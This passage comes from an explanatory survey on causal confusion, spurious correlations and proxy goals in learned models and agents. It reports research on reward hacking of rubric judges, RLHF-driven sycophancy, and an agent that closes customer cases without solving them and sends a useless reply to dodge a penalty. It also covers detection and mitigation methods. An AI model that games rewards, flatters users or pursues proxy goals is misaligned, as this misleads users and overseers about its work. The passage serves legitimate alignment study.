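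A list of qualities can also be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) examines rubrics, the lists of criteria that language models write for grading answers. In one example, the rubric checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer that got the capital right but another fact wrong received full reward. If Crome's list omitted a quality, the method would create no pairs for it, and the reward model would have to learn it from the original preferences.

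Using human labels does not avoid the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to labelers' tendency to prefer agreement, which the reward model learns and policy training then amplifies. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels from the same people would not help. It also shows that strong optimization can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average, because the policy moves toward the highest-scoring answers, and a few agreeable answers can have exceptionally high scores.

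One way to look for such problems is to compare judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

true quality + bias + noise,

and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A constant difference between them could just mean that one is more generous, but a growing difference suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

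Subtracting one judge's score from the other's removes the true quality and any bias the judges share. If both judges overrate confident answers by the same amount, a policy that becomes more confident raises both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. For math problems, developers can detect this by checking the final answers. For open-ended conversation, which has no such check, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max to compare policies trained with reward models from the same Qwen family. Crome's best-of-N test used GPT-4 to judge a reward model trained on Gemini's rewrites, which makes a shared bias less likely but does not rule it out.

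## What changes when the model is an agent that acts over many steps?

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next. A proxy that was harmless in recorded data can therefore cause an agent to make mistakes once it starts to act. The clearest examples come from imitation learning, in which developers train a policy on recordings of an expert performing a task. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each observation, much as a classifier predicts a label.

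### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives images of only the windshield. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

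This shortcut can score well on recorded driving. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. A network that relied on the view of the road and got 3% of frames wrong would score lower. But when a network that follows the light drives the car, the light depends on the network's own actions. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes.

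The confounder here is what the driver was doing a moment earlier. It determines whether the light is on, and it also affects the next action, because someone who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. The light itself has no effect on the driver. De Haan and colleagues treat the switch from driver to network as an intervention on the observations. They prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting what the expert would do under such interventions requires the correct causal graph.

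### Why more information made imitators worse

One symptom of this problem is that a policy performs worse when it receives more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks learned to drive in a realistic video game, with or without a record of the car's recent path. Lower perplexity means that a network predicts recorded actions better.

| Input | Perplexity on recordings | Distance driven | Interventions needed | Collisions |
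|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The recent path is useful to a driver, but it also reveals the previous action. Anyone who chose between these two networks by their error on recordings would have picked the worse driver. (The number of collisions varied a lot, so that difference is the least certain.)

To isolate the effect, the researchers added the previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong and a one-legged robot called Hopper. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better than the ordinary policies but scored lower in the game.

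### Testing many causal graphs with one network

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. First, they train a single network to act under every hypothesis about which observed variables influence the expert. A hypothesis G is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each variable that counts as a cause. If X is the list of observed values, the network receives

[X ⊙ G, G],

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This sets every supposedly irrelevant variable to zero, and the second copy of G tells the network which variables are hidden. Training draws a new G at random each time. With n variables, the finished network contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible hypotheses.

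The second stage looks for the right hypothesis. Recordings cannot settle this, because a wrong hypothesis may fit them just as well, so the researchers gather new evidence in one of two ways:

- They let a mixture of the policies act, pick the situations in which the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.
- They run individual policies and record the total reward of each run, without asking the expert anything.

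In both cases, a linear regression estimates how much each variable contributes to good performance, and the search then favors hypotheses that include the helpful variables. This keeps the search manageable because the regression needs only one weight per variable, even though the Pong policy's 30 variables allow more than a billion hypotheses. However, this method could miss variables that help only in combination.

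On Hopper and on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, trial runs and expert queries both identified the correct variables. Trial runs recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. Expert queries recovered part of it, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do equally well. In the Atari games, only trial runs helped. The researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

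Trial runs require a reward, which imitation learning normally does not need, and they would be dangerous on a real road if the policy being tested ignored pedestrians. The method also requires each variable to describe a separate aspect of the situation. When the researchers blended MountainCar's three inputs, so that each contained some information about the previous action, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For images, another network has to extract the variables first, and it may not represent the brake light as a separate variable.

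### Hiding objects or pointing them out

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method that needs neither an expert nor trial runs. In ordinary Pong, cloned policies relied partly on the score at the top of the screen and played poorly when it was hidden. Policies trained with the score hidden played well whether or not it was visible. That fix required someone to know what to hide, whereas OREO hides objects at random.

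OREO first trains a network to describe images with 512 codes. Parts of the image that show similar things, such as the paddles or the digits of the score, tend to share a code. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with a probability of one half, which hides every part of the image with that code. The policy therefore cannot depend on any single object. Hiding small random pieces works less well, probably because the remaining pieces still reveal the object.

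The tests used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, plain behavioral cloning averaged 73.2%, hiding random pieces averaged 79.0%, and OREO averaged 105.6%. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average. OREO hides the ball as often as the printed action, because its choice of what to hide doesn't depend on which one matters.

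Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, object that OREO only weakens a policy's attention to a proxy. Their method hides proxies completely by using an intervention that is often available, the choice of starting state. They start each demonstration from a random state, for example with random positions and speeds. An observation stays visible only if some starting variable is statistically linked both to it and to one of the expert's actions soon afterward. A brake light unrelated to the random starting state would be hidden.

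If the expert reacts only to observations that reflect the underlying state, and the causal relations stay the same throughout a demonstration, the method never hides a real cause, although it may leave some proxies visible. The method was tested on two simple control tasks, including CartPole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole.

Another option is to ask the teacher. Suppose a robot arm learns to pick up a cup while a bowl always stands 10 centimeters to the cup's left. Three rules would produce the same movements: aim at the cup, aim 10 centimeters to the right of the bowl, or aim at the average of these two targets. If someone moves the bowl 30 centimeters, the second rule misses the cup by 30 centimeters and the third by 15. More demonstrations with the original arrangement would not help the robot choose between the rules.

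In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher attaches small markers to the objects that matter and names them aloud. Software blacks out everything else in the training images. The robot learns features, including the markers' positions, from these masked images, and a second network learns to extract the same features from the full images. The robot can then work without markers or spoken instructions.

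In a simulated task, the robot practiced picking up a block from the left and right sides of a table. After 120 demonstrations, it could almost always pick up the block from the middle too, while every competing method succeeded less than 20% of the time. In a study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or eleven without. Robots trained with the markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning.

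Some of this gain may have come from the marker positions making the robot's movements more precise, rather than from removing proxies. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for the new method. Dai and colleagues also warn that teachers may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. If a teacher forgot an essential object, the robot would learn to ignore part of the intended feature, much as it would if counterfactual edits were incomplete.

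### Invariance when effects are delayed

Invariant causal prediction looks for variables that predict a target in the same way in every environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapts this to reinforcement learning, for environments that share the same underlying states, rules for how actions change those states, and reward, but have different observations. For example, the lighting in a room may change while the physics of the robot stays the same. The goal is to learn a representation that keeps the underlying state and discards the rest.

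The direct causes of the target are enough for a single prediction, but an agent's representation must include all the causal ancestors of reward, meaning everything that affects it now or later. In CartPole, the reward depends only on the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, so a search for the direct causes of reward would leave out how fast the cart and pole are moving. The agent needs this information because an upright pole that is falling fast earns the same reward now as one at rest, but calls for a different action.

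Zhang and colleagues prove that these ancestors form a suitable representation in every environment of the family. To identify them, developers need training environments that differ in the right ways. The theory assumes that each observation fully reveals the underlying state, and that environments differ by an intervention on one observed variable. It would not cover two factories whose robot arms differ in weight, because the same action would have different effects in each.

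The agent's behavior also determines which states appear in the data. If an agent mostly explores the left of one room and the right of another, making the representations of the two rooms statistically alike would confuse left with right. Han, Zheng and colleagues solve this in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* by replaying the same sequence of actions in each environment. If actions have nearly predictable effects and the starting states match, the underlying states stay matched while the images differ. Training uses the MMD distance to pull the representations of matched images together. It also pushes the representations of randomly chosen images apart, which prevents the network from giving every image the same representation.

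They tested this method, PA-SF, on four simulated robot-arm tasks, training in three environments and testing with new backgrounds. The table shows the error remaining at the end of each task, so lower numbers are better. MISA is Zhang and colleagues' method, and the last column shows results for agents trained and tested in a single environment.

| Task | No invariance training | MISA | PA-SF | Single environment |
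|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Open a door | 0.194 | 0.255 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Push a puck | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Pick up an object | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

PA-SF closed more than half of the gap in every task, while MISA did worse than no invariance training. Han and colleagues suggest that MISA struggled because its representation suits one goal at a time, and these agents had to reach many. To use PA-SF, developers must know which environment each observation came from and be able to repeat an exact sequence of actions in every environment, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a busy kitchen.

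### Recombining recorded experience

A counterfactual example for an agent is a changed transition (a state, an action and the next state). *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) presents CoDA, a method that creates new transitions by swapping parts of recorded ones.

Suppose a robot has two arms. In one recording the left arm reaches forward while the right arm rests, and in another the left arm rests while the right arm lifts. As long as the arms are far apart, neither affects the other, so CoDA can join the left arm's movement from the first recording to the right arm's from the second. The combined movement never happened, but it obeys the laws of physics. CoDA rejects the swap unless the arms are far enough apart in both recordings and in the new combination. With n recorded transitions and m independent parts there are nᵐ combinations,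 so 1,000 transitions of two arms yield up to a million.

Pitis and colleagues wanted agents to learn from less data, and CoDA substantially improved performance in tasks with independent parts. Swapping those parts between recordings can also help against proxies. Suppose the right arm was always raised when the left arm grasped something. Reweighting the recordings could not separate the two, because none of them show a grasp without the right arm raised. The recombined data include grasps with the right arm in every recorded position.

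This method requires more knowledge of the task than invariance does. Developers must divide the state into objects and have a way to tell when those objects interact. Pitis and colleagues trained a network to detect the interactions. If the network misses a collision between two billiard balls, the new data will show one ball passing through the other. A new transition may also need a new reward, which developers must be able to calculate.

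Some common techniques need only a simple version of this knowledge. For example, changing the lighting or texture of an image assumes that appearance does not affect movement. *MoCoDA* (2022) replaces swapping with a learned model of how each part changes. Developers can then choose which combinations of states and actions to generate, including ones that were never recorded, but errors in the model become errors in the training data.

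### Searching the web for the wrong reason

Language-model agents choose among tools such as web search and a program that runs code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches agents to choose tools based on irrelevant cues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from web search and 500 math problems that benefit from running Python code. In the main experiment, a cue appeared in every factual question and in no math problem. Each training run used one of three cues: a label that looked like a reference to a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between special tags.

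The researchers then gave the agents new math problems with and without the cue. The GSM8K test set consists of school-level word problems, and DeepMath is harder. The last column gives the difference for agents trained with an added penalty for unnecessary tool calls.

| Cue | Math problems | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Difference | Difference after training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
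| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | 0.0 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | 0.0 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +0.2 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +0.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +0.3 |

An agent can search the web, ignore what it finds and still solve the problem. With the web-index label, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers alone would have shown almost no sign of the shortcut. The shortcut did more harm with the answer-format instruction, where accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6% when the cue was present.

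The training algorithm, GRPO, helps to explain why the reward did not prevent this. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. All eight sampled answers to a factual question came after the same cue, so a successful search made the agent more likely to search in response to the whole prompt, including the cue. The agent never saw the cue on a problem where searching was useless.

### When the shortcut formed

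The reverse experiment had a different result. Yang and colleagues added code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the math problems and looked for unneeded Python calls on factual questions. The cues had little more effect on these agents than on agents trained without any cue.

They attribute this to how well the agent had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on held-out math problems stayed between 45% and 50%. If using Python rarely led to more reward, the agent had little rewarded Python use to associate with the cue.

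To test whether the code-like cues were just weaker, the researchers swapped the cues between tasks. Search-like cues on math problems still produced no shortcut to Python. Code-like cues on factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, far less than the search-like cues had. A shortcut seemed to form only when the agent could use the tool well and the cue's meaning suited the tool.

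This suggests that agents could acquire more shortcuts as they become more capable. But the evidence is limited, because the experiment compares two tools that may differ in ways other than how well the agent had learned them. A more direct test would track the agent's use of one tool as it gets better at using it. Every result also comes from a single training run of one small model.

The effect also depended on how strongly the cue correlated with needing a search. Using the answer-format instruction as the cue, the researchers varied the share of cued training questions that called for a search. Unneeded searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, 12.1 points at 90%, and 11.7 points at 80%. The increase was zero at 70% and about 1 to 2 points at 60% and 50%. If other cues behave similarly, developers would need to know about a cue, but could then prevent the shortcut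 by including a moderate number of counterexamples, without balancing the data exactly.

### Judging each tool call

The penalty that removed the shortcut does not require anyone to name the cue. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question and each tool call and judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. The agent's reward is

1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call.

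A correct answer earns 0.5 after one unneeded search and 0 after two, which is what a wrong answer with no search earns. Accuracy on cued GSM8K problems was about 92% with the penalty and 82% to 86% without it.

The penalty nearly eliminated the effect of the cue. It supervises the decision itself, so it discourages an unneeded search whether or not a cue caused it. Unlike consistency training, it is not an invariance method, because it does not compare the agent's behavior on two versions of a prompt. It would do nothing about a cue that made the agent prefer one necessary tool to another. The result also depends on the judge, which, like the agent, could be influenced by a cue that looks like a reference.

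It is less clear how the agent learned the right lesson. The cue never appeared on a math problem in the main training data, so the penalty could not have punished the exact mistake that the tests measured. The judge may have rejected searches on easy factual questions, weakening the link between the cue and searching. The agent might also have become reluctant to search at all. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on math problems, so their results don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

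### Spurious correlations in memory

Many language-model agents save notes about past tasks and look them up later. This creates a second feedback loop, which *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines. Unlike a misleading cue in a prompt, a misleading note remains available after the task ends. If the agent acts on the note in a later task, the record of that action becomes another note that seems to support the first.

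In the study's example of a household agent, the type of task is a confounder, because heating tasks bring up old notes that mention a microwave and also require the agent to go to the microwave. The agent may learn to go there whenever a note mentions one. Other confounders are unrecorded, such as a preference the user never stated. Notes can also create a collider. If an agent saves a note only when something goes well, details that had nothing to do with the success can become linked to it, much as an archive of selected X-rays can link pneumonia to the absence of a scanner mark.

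The researchers tested four memory systems on tasks that included such patterns. Memory made agents both more accurate and more easily misled. Without memory, the language model Qwen3.6-27B was 51.9% accurate on household tasks, and its rate of spurious reasoning was 7.3% when the confounder was unrecorded. With a memory system called AriGraph, accuracy rose to 86.2% and spurious reasoning to 77.4%. Both rose because a system that is good at finding related notes also finds the misleading ones. One such note could lower the accuracy of decisions several steps later.

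The proposed remedy, CAMEL, applies the invariance principle to the memory and leaves the language model unchanged. Each note has a numerical representation, used to find notes related to a new task. CAMEL subtracts from it the average representation of notes from the same step, assuming that what those notes share is context. It decides whether to save a note based on how novel the note is rather than whether the agent succeeded, which avoids the collider. When the agent looks something up, CAMEL shifts the query slightly in directions that mostly distinguish one step from another, and ranks notes lower if their relevance changes a lot.

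With Llama 4 and AriGraph, CAMEL raised accuracy on household tasks from 71.6% to 83.2% and lowered spurious reasoning under unrecorded confounding from 61.8% to 42.5%, which is still high. Subtracting the average could also remove an important fact if all the notes from one step recorded it.

### From a proxy for a decision to a proxy goal

The brake light and the search cue each influence one kind of decision, and someone who knows the task can judge that decision on its own. A proxy goal is harder to detect by judging single decisions. Suppose developers want an agent that handles customer complaints to solve the customer's problem, but it has learned to aim for closing the case. Looking up the order, issuing a refund and writing a clear reply serve both goals, so a judge that checks whether each step was necessary would approve them all. The two goals lead to different actions only when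 the agent can close a case without solving the problem. If no such case comes up in training, the proxy goal never produces a wrong step that the judge could penalize.

Hiding the proxy would not work either. To do its job, the agent needs to know whether a case is open, just as the CoinRun agent needs to see the walls. A representation that keeps every causal ancestor of reward would rightly include the case's status if it affects what the agent can do next. The agent could then have an ideal representation of its situation and still use it to pursue the wrong goal.

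Correcting individual decisions may also fail to change the goal behind them. If an agent aims to close cases and developers penalize it for closing them without a reply, it can avoid the penalty by sending a useless reply first. An agent that has only learned to search when it sees a certain label has no such goal, so it doesn't have the same reason to look for a workaround.

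## What can be done when nobody has named the proxy?

Most of the methods so far require someone to know what to correct for. Developers have to record the proxy for group DRO, name it for label-preserving edits, and list the cues for consistency training. With Crome, nobody has to name a proxy, but a language model has to list the intended qualities. A proxy goal such as closing cases may not occur to anyone until an agent has pursued it. Developers can still look for signs of an unknown proxy in a model's training errors, in disagreements between models that fit the same data, or in situations where an agent gets much less reward than it could.

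### Learning from a model's mistakes

A network that relies on a proxy makes many of its mistakes where the proxy points to the wrong answer. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use these mistakes in place of group labels. They train an initial network briefly, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a final network on data with extra copies of those examples.

On Waterbirds, the initial network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up only 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the network's errors. The final network scored 86.7% on the worst group, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO, which uses a group label for every training image. When the researchers replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, the score hardly changed (86%), so the extra copies help because they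 come from the right groups rather than because those particular images are difficult.

The initial network has to stop training at the right moment. If it trains too long, it memorizes the exceptions and leaves no errors to list. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and the number of copies by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds, and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. So someone still has to name the proxy, but only for the validation data, and on Waterbirds 119 labeled images were enough.

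Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a similar idea to infer data environments when nobody has recorded them. They take an ordinarily trained reference model and split the training examples into the two environments that maximize this model's IRMv1 penalty. They then train a new model on the inferred environments with an invariance method or group DRO.

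On Colored MNIST, the reference model bases its predictions on color. The most revealing division puts digits whose color matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Color then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first environment and never in the second, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. In the original environments, color was correct 90% and 80% of the time, and the penalty for the best color-only predictor was 0.0098 × λ. With the new division, the penalty for the same predictor would be about 1.46 × λ. IRM's test accuracy was 68.4% with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones.

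This works only if the reference model has learned the proxy. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of flipped labels below 10%, shape became the better predictor and the reference model learned shape instead. The inferred environments then made shape look unreliable, and the final model generalized poorly. On Waterbirds, partially trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, probably because networks learn easy features such as background color early.

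Neither method helps when the proxy is always right in training, because following it then causes no errors. The original CoinRun levels are an example.

### Why the errors are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no cleverer way of dividing the data can remove the need for an assumption. In their example, shape matches the label in 75% of the merged data and color in 85%, with independent errors. Two different processes could have produced these data:

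- Shape is the intended feature and matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Color is the proxy, with a match rate of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Color is the intended feature and matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Shape is the proxy, with a match rate of 80% in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the environments are equally large, the two processes produce identical merged data. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, color alone in 21.25%, shape alone in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A method that receives only the merged examples cannot tell which process produced them, so it must fail for at least one of the two. The researchers confirmed this by building an image dataset for each process and reversing the proxy at test time.

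| Method | Uses recorded environments | Test accuracy when shape is intended | Test accuracy when color is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference treats whatever the reference model has learned as the proxy. The reference model learned color in both datasets, so the method discarded color even in the last column, where color was the intended feature.

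Lin and colleagues show that for any merged dataset of this kind, another causal process would produce the same data but have different invariant features. Just Train Twice and environment inference get around this by assuming that networks learn the proxy more readily than the intended feature. This is often true when the proxy is a background or color, but developers who don't know what the proxy is cannot easily check the assumption.

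Developers can also use extra information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. Lin and colleagues' method learns to divide the data into environments using only this information. Developers need some reason to think that the proxy's strength varies with time or place, but they don't need to know what the proxy is.

### Several rules that fit the same data

Developers who don't know which feature is the proxy can train a model for each possibility and choose between them later. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain their method, DivDis, with a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would both label these photographs perfectly. If the developers have both classifiers, a single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which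 one is right.

DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which learns to predict the training labels. The heads also receive unlabeled photographs from the setting where the model will be used, including some cows on sand and camels on grass. On these photographs, training minimizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about another's.

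Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabeled photographs. Two heads that both classify by the animal always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If one classifies by the animal and the other by the background, they agree on half the photographs, and their mutual information is zero. Training the heads to disagree as much as possible would be less useful, because one head could reverse the other's answer on every unlabeled photograph while relying on the same feature. Such a pair also has 1 bit of mutual information, so DivDis penalizes it.

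People choose a head by labeling the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeping the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though one was sometimes enough. A person can also choose by comparing the parts of an image that influence each head, which requires no new labels.

The researchers tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. An ensemble of two ordinary networks scored 34.8% on the worst group. Using labels to pick the better of two such networks gave only 36.0%, evidently because both had learned the background. DivDis scored 82.4%. With 4 labels, it did better than last-layer retraining did with 128.

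It was less successful on the celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% when group labels were available for choosing its settings and 40.6% when they were not.

DivDis needs no labels for most of its new data, but those data must include situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended reason. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the proportion of these situations was not ideal for the method. DivDis worked best when the proxy gave the right answer in half of the unlabeled examples. D-BAT, which trains a new model to disagree with an existing one on all the unlabeled examples, worked best when the proxy was always wrong there. Developers would struggle to arrange either proportion for an unknown proxy.

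Accuracy also depended on the choice of network and pretraining, dropping by up to 20 points with the second-best choice. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. This is a serious limitation for tasks with many proxies, where two models could each learn a different proxy without either learning the intended feature. The results are also optimistic, because Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always choose the best of the trained models.

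### Two possible goals for the CoinRun agent

Armstrong and colleagues applied a related idea, which they call concept extrapolation, to CoinRun. In concept extrapolation, an agent extends concepts from its training to new situations. Their agent received rewards only on the original levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps.

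A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, roughly one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the right candidate by looking at a high-scoring image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the coin candidate as its reward. The researchers also tried a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidates, so no person had to choose between them.

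| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that mostly moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Part of its improvement could come from extra practice on levels with moved coins, and the researchers did not report a control agent with the same practice and a different reward, which would have tested this. The agent's behavior is more persuasive evidence that its goal had changed, because it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the right candidates in other tasks.

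The human choice was also unusually easy, because a single picture can show the difference between getting a coin and reaching a wall. That wouldn't be enough to tell whether an agent is trying to solve customers' problems or to close their cases.

The optimistic view that capable agents won't need a special algorithm for this assumes that they are already trying to find out what their designers intended. An agent good enough to do scientific research should notice, when it first meets a moved coin, that its past rewards fit two goals. It could then ask a person or run an experiment. But an agent that simply aims for the right-hand end could recognize the ambiguity and have no reason to resolve it.

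### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

DivDis and ACE depend on someone supplying data that happen to include distinguishing situations. Another strategy is to search for such situations. If an agent pursues the wrong goal, they are the situations in which it earns much less than it could. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures this shortfall as regret:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

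Here θ is a level, V(π, θ) is the reward that policy π can expect to earn there, and π′ ranges over all possible policies. The training objective, minimax expected regret, is to make the highest regret on any level as low as possible:

minimize over π: max over θ of regret(π, θ).

This resembles group DRO, with levels in place of groups and regret in place of loss. Group DRO can give extra weight to groups that are merely difficult, and using regret avoids this. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and in one maze the cheese is behind solid walls. Every policy earns nothing there, so a search for the lowest reward would pick that maze, but a search for the highest regret would not, because the regret is zero.

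Suppose the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, and the mouse has learned to go to the corner. The mouse's regret is zero on the usual levels but high when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary, a program that selects training levels with high regret, will therefore choose levels with the cheese elsewhere as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. The adversary needs the intended reward to calculate regret, but nobody has to identify the corner as the proxy.

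Choosing levels in this way resembles an intervention. The usual rule for generating mazes links the cheese to the corner. When the adversary chooses the cheese's position, it removes that link, just as the technician who stamped every X-ray removed the link between hospital and scanner mark. Unlike the technician, the adversary responds to the policy's current mistakes. If the mouse started following a different proxy, levels that separated the cheese from the new proxy would have the highest regret.

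### Why regret gives a guarantee

The researchers prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about minimax expected regret. The first assumes that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the highest possible intended reward by more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

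**Ordinary training can produce the proxy goal.** Suppose training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum. If α ≤ ε, it may stop at a policy that, after deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than βC.

This can happen because a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the loss is at most 0.01, and training that stops within 0.02 of the maximum may end with this policy. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the policy loses more than 0.8 on average. The lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires two goals to have the same best policies throughout training, but this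 theorem requires only near-agreement. The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible.

**Minimax expected regret rules it out.** If training instead stops at a policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, that policy earns within ε of the best possible intended reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally, with zero regret, in every level, so the lowest achievable value is zero. The trained policy's regret is then at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret over any mix of levels. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

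The proof is short because the adversary can choose any level the agent will later meet. The theorem does not cover situations outside that range. Its guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse may open only one. The best policy opens each door half the time, so a regret of 0.5 is unavoidable. A policy that also had a regret of 0.5 on levels with visible cheese would satisfy the objective equally well. A refined objective that continues to reduce regret on the other levels could address this.

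### Cheese, dishes, keys and chests

The researchers tested these ideas with simulated mice in three kinds of maze.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
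| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In the last task, collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but a mouse that keeps collecting them when chests are scarce wastes time.

They compared three training methods. Domain randomization trains the policy on levels drawn from a fixed mix. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the same mix, but stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the policy only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high.

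Level replay can make rare levels more common but cannot produce a kind of level that the mix lacks. Like reweighting, it therefore needs overlap. ACCEL can create new levels, much as an editor creates counterfactual examples. In the main experiments, the researchers did not let ACCEL turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed this in a separate experiment, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

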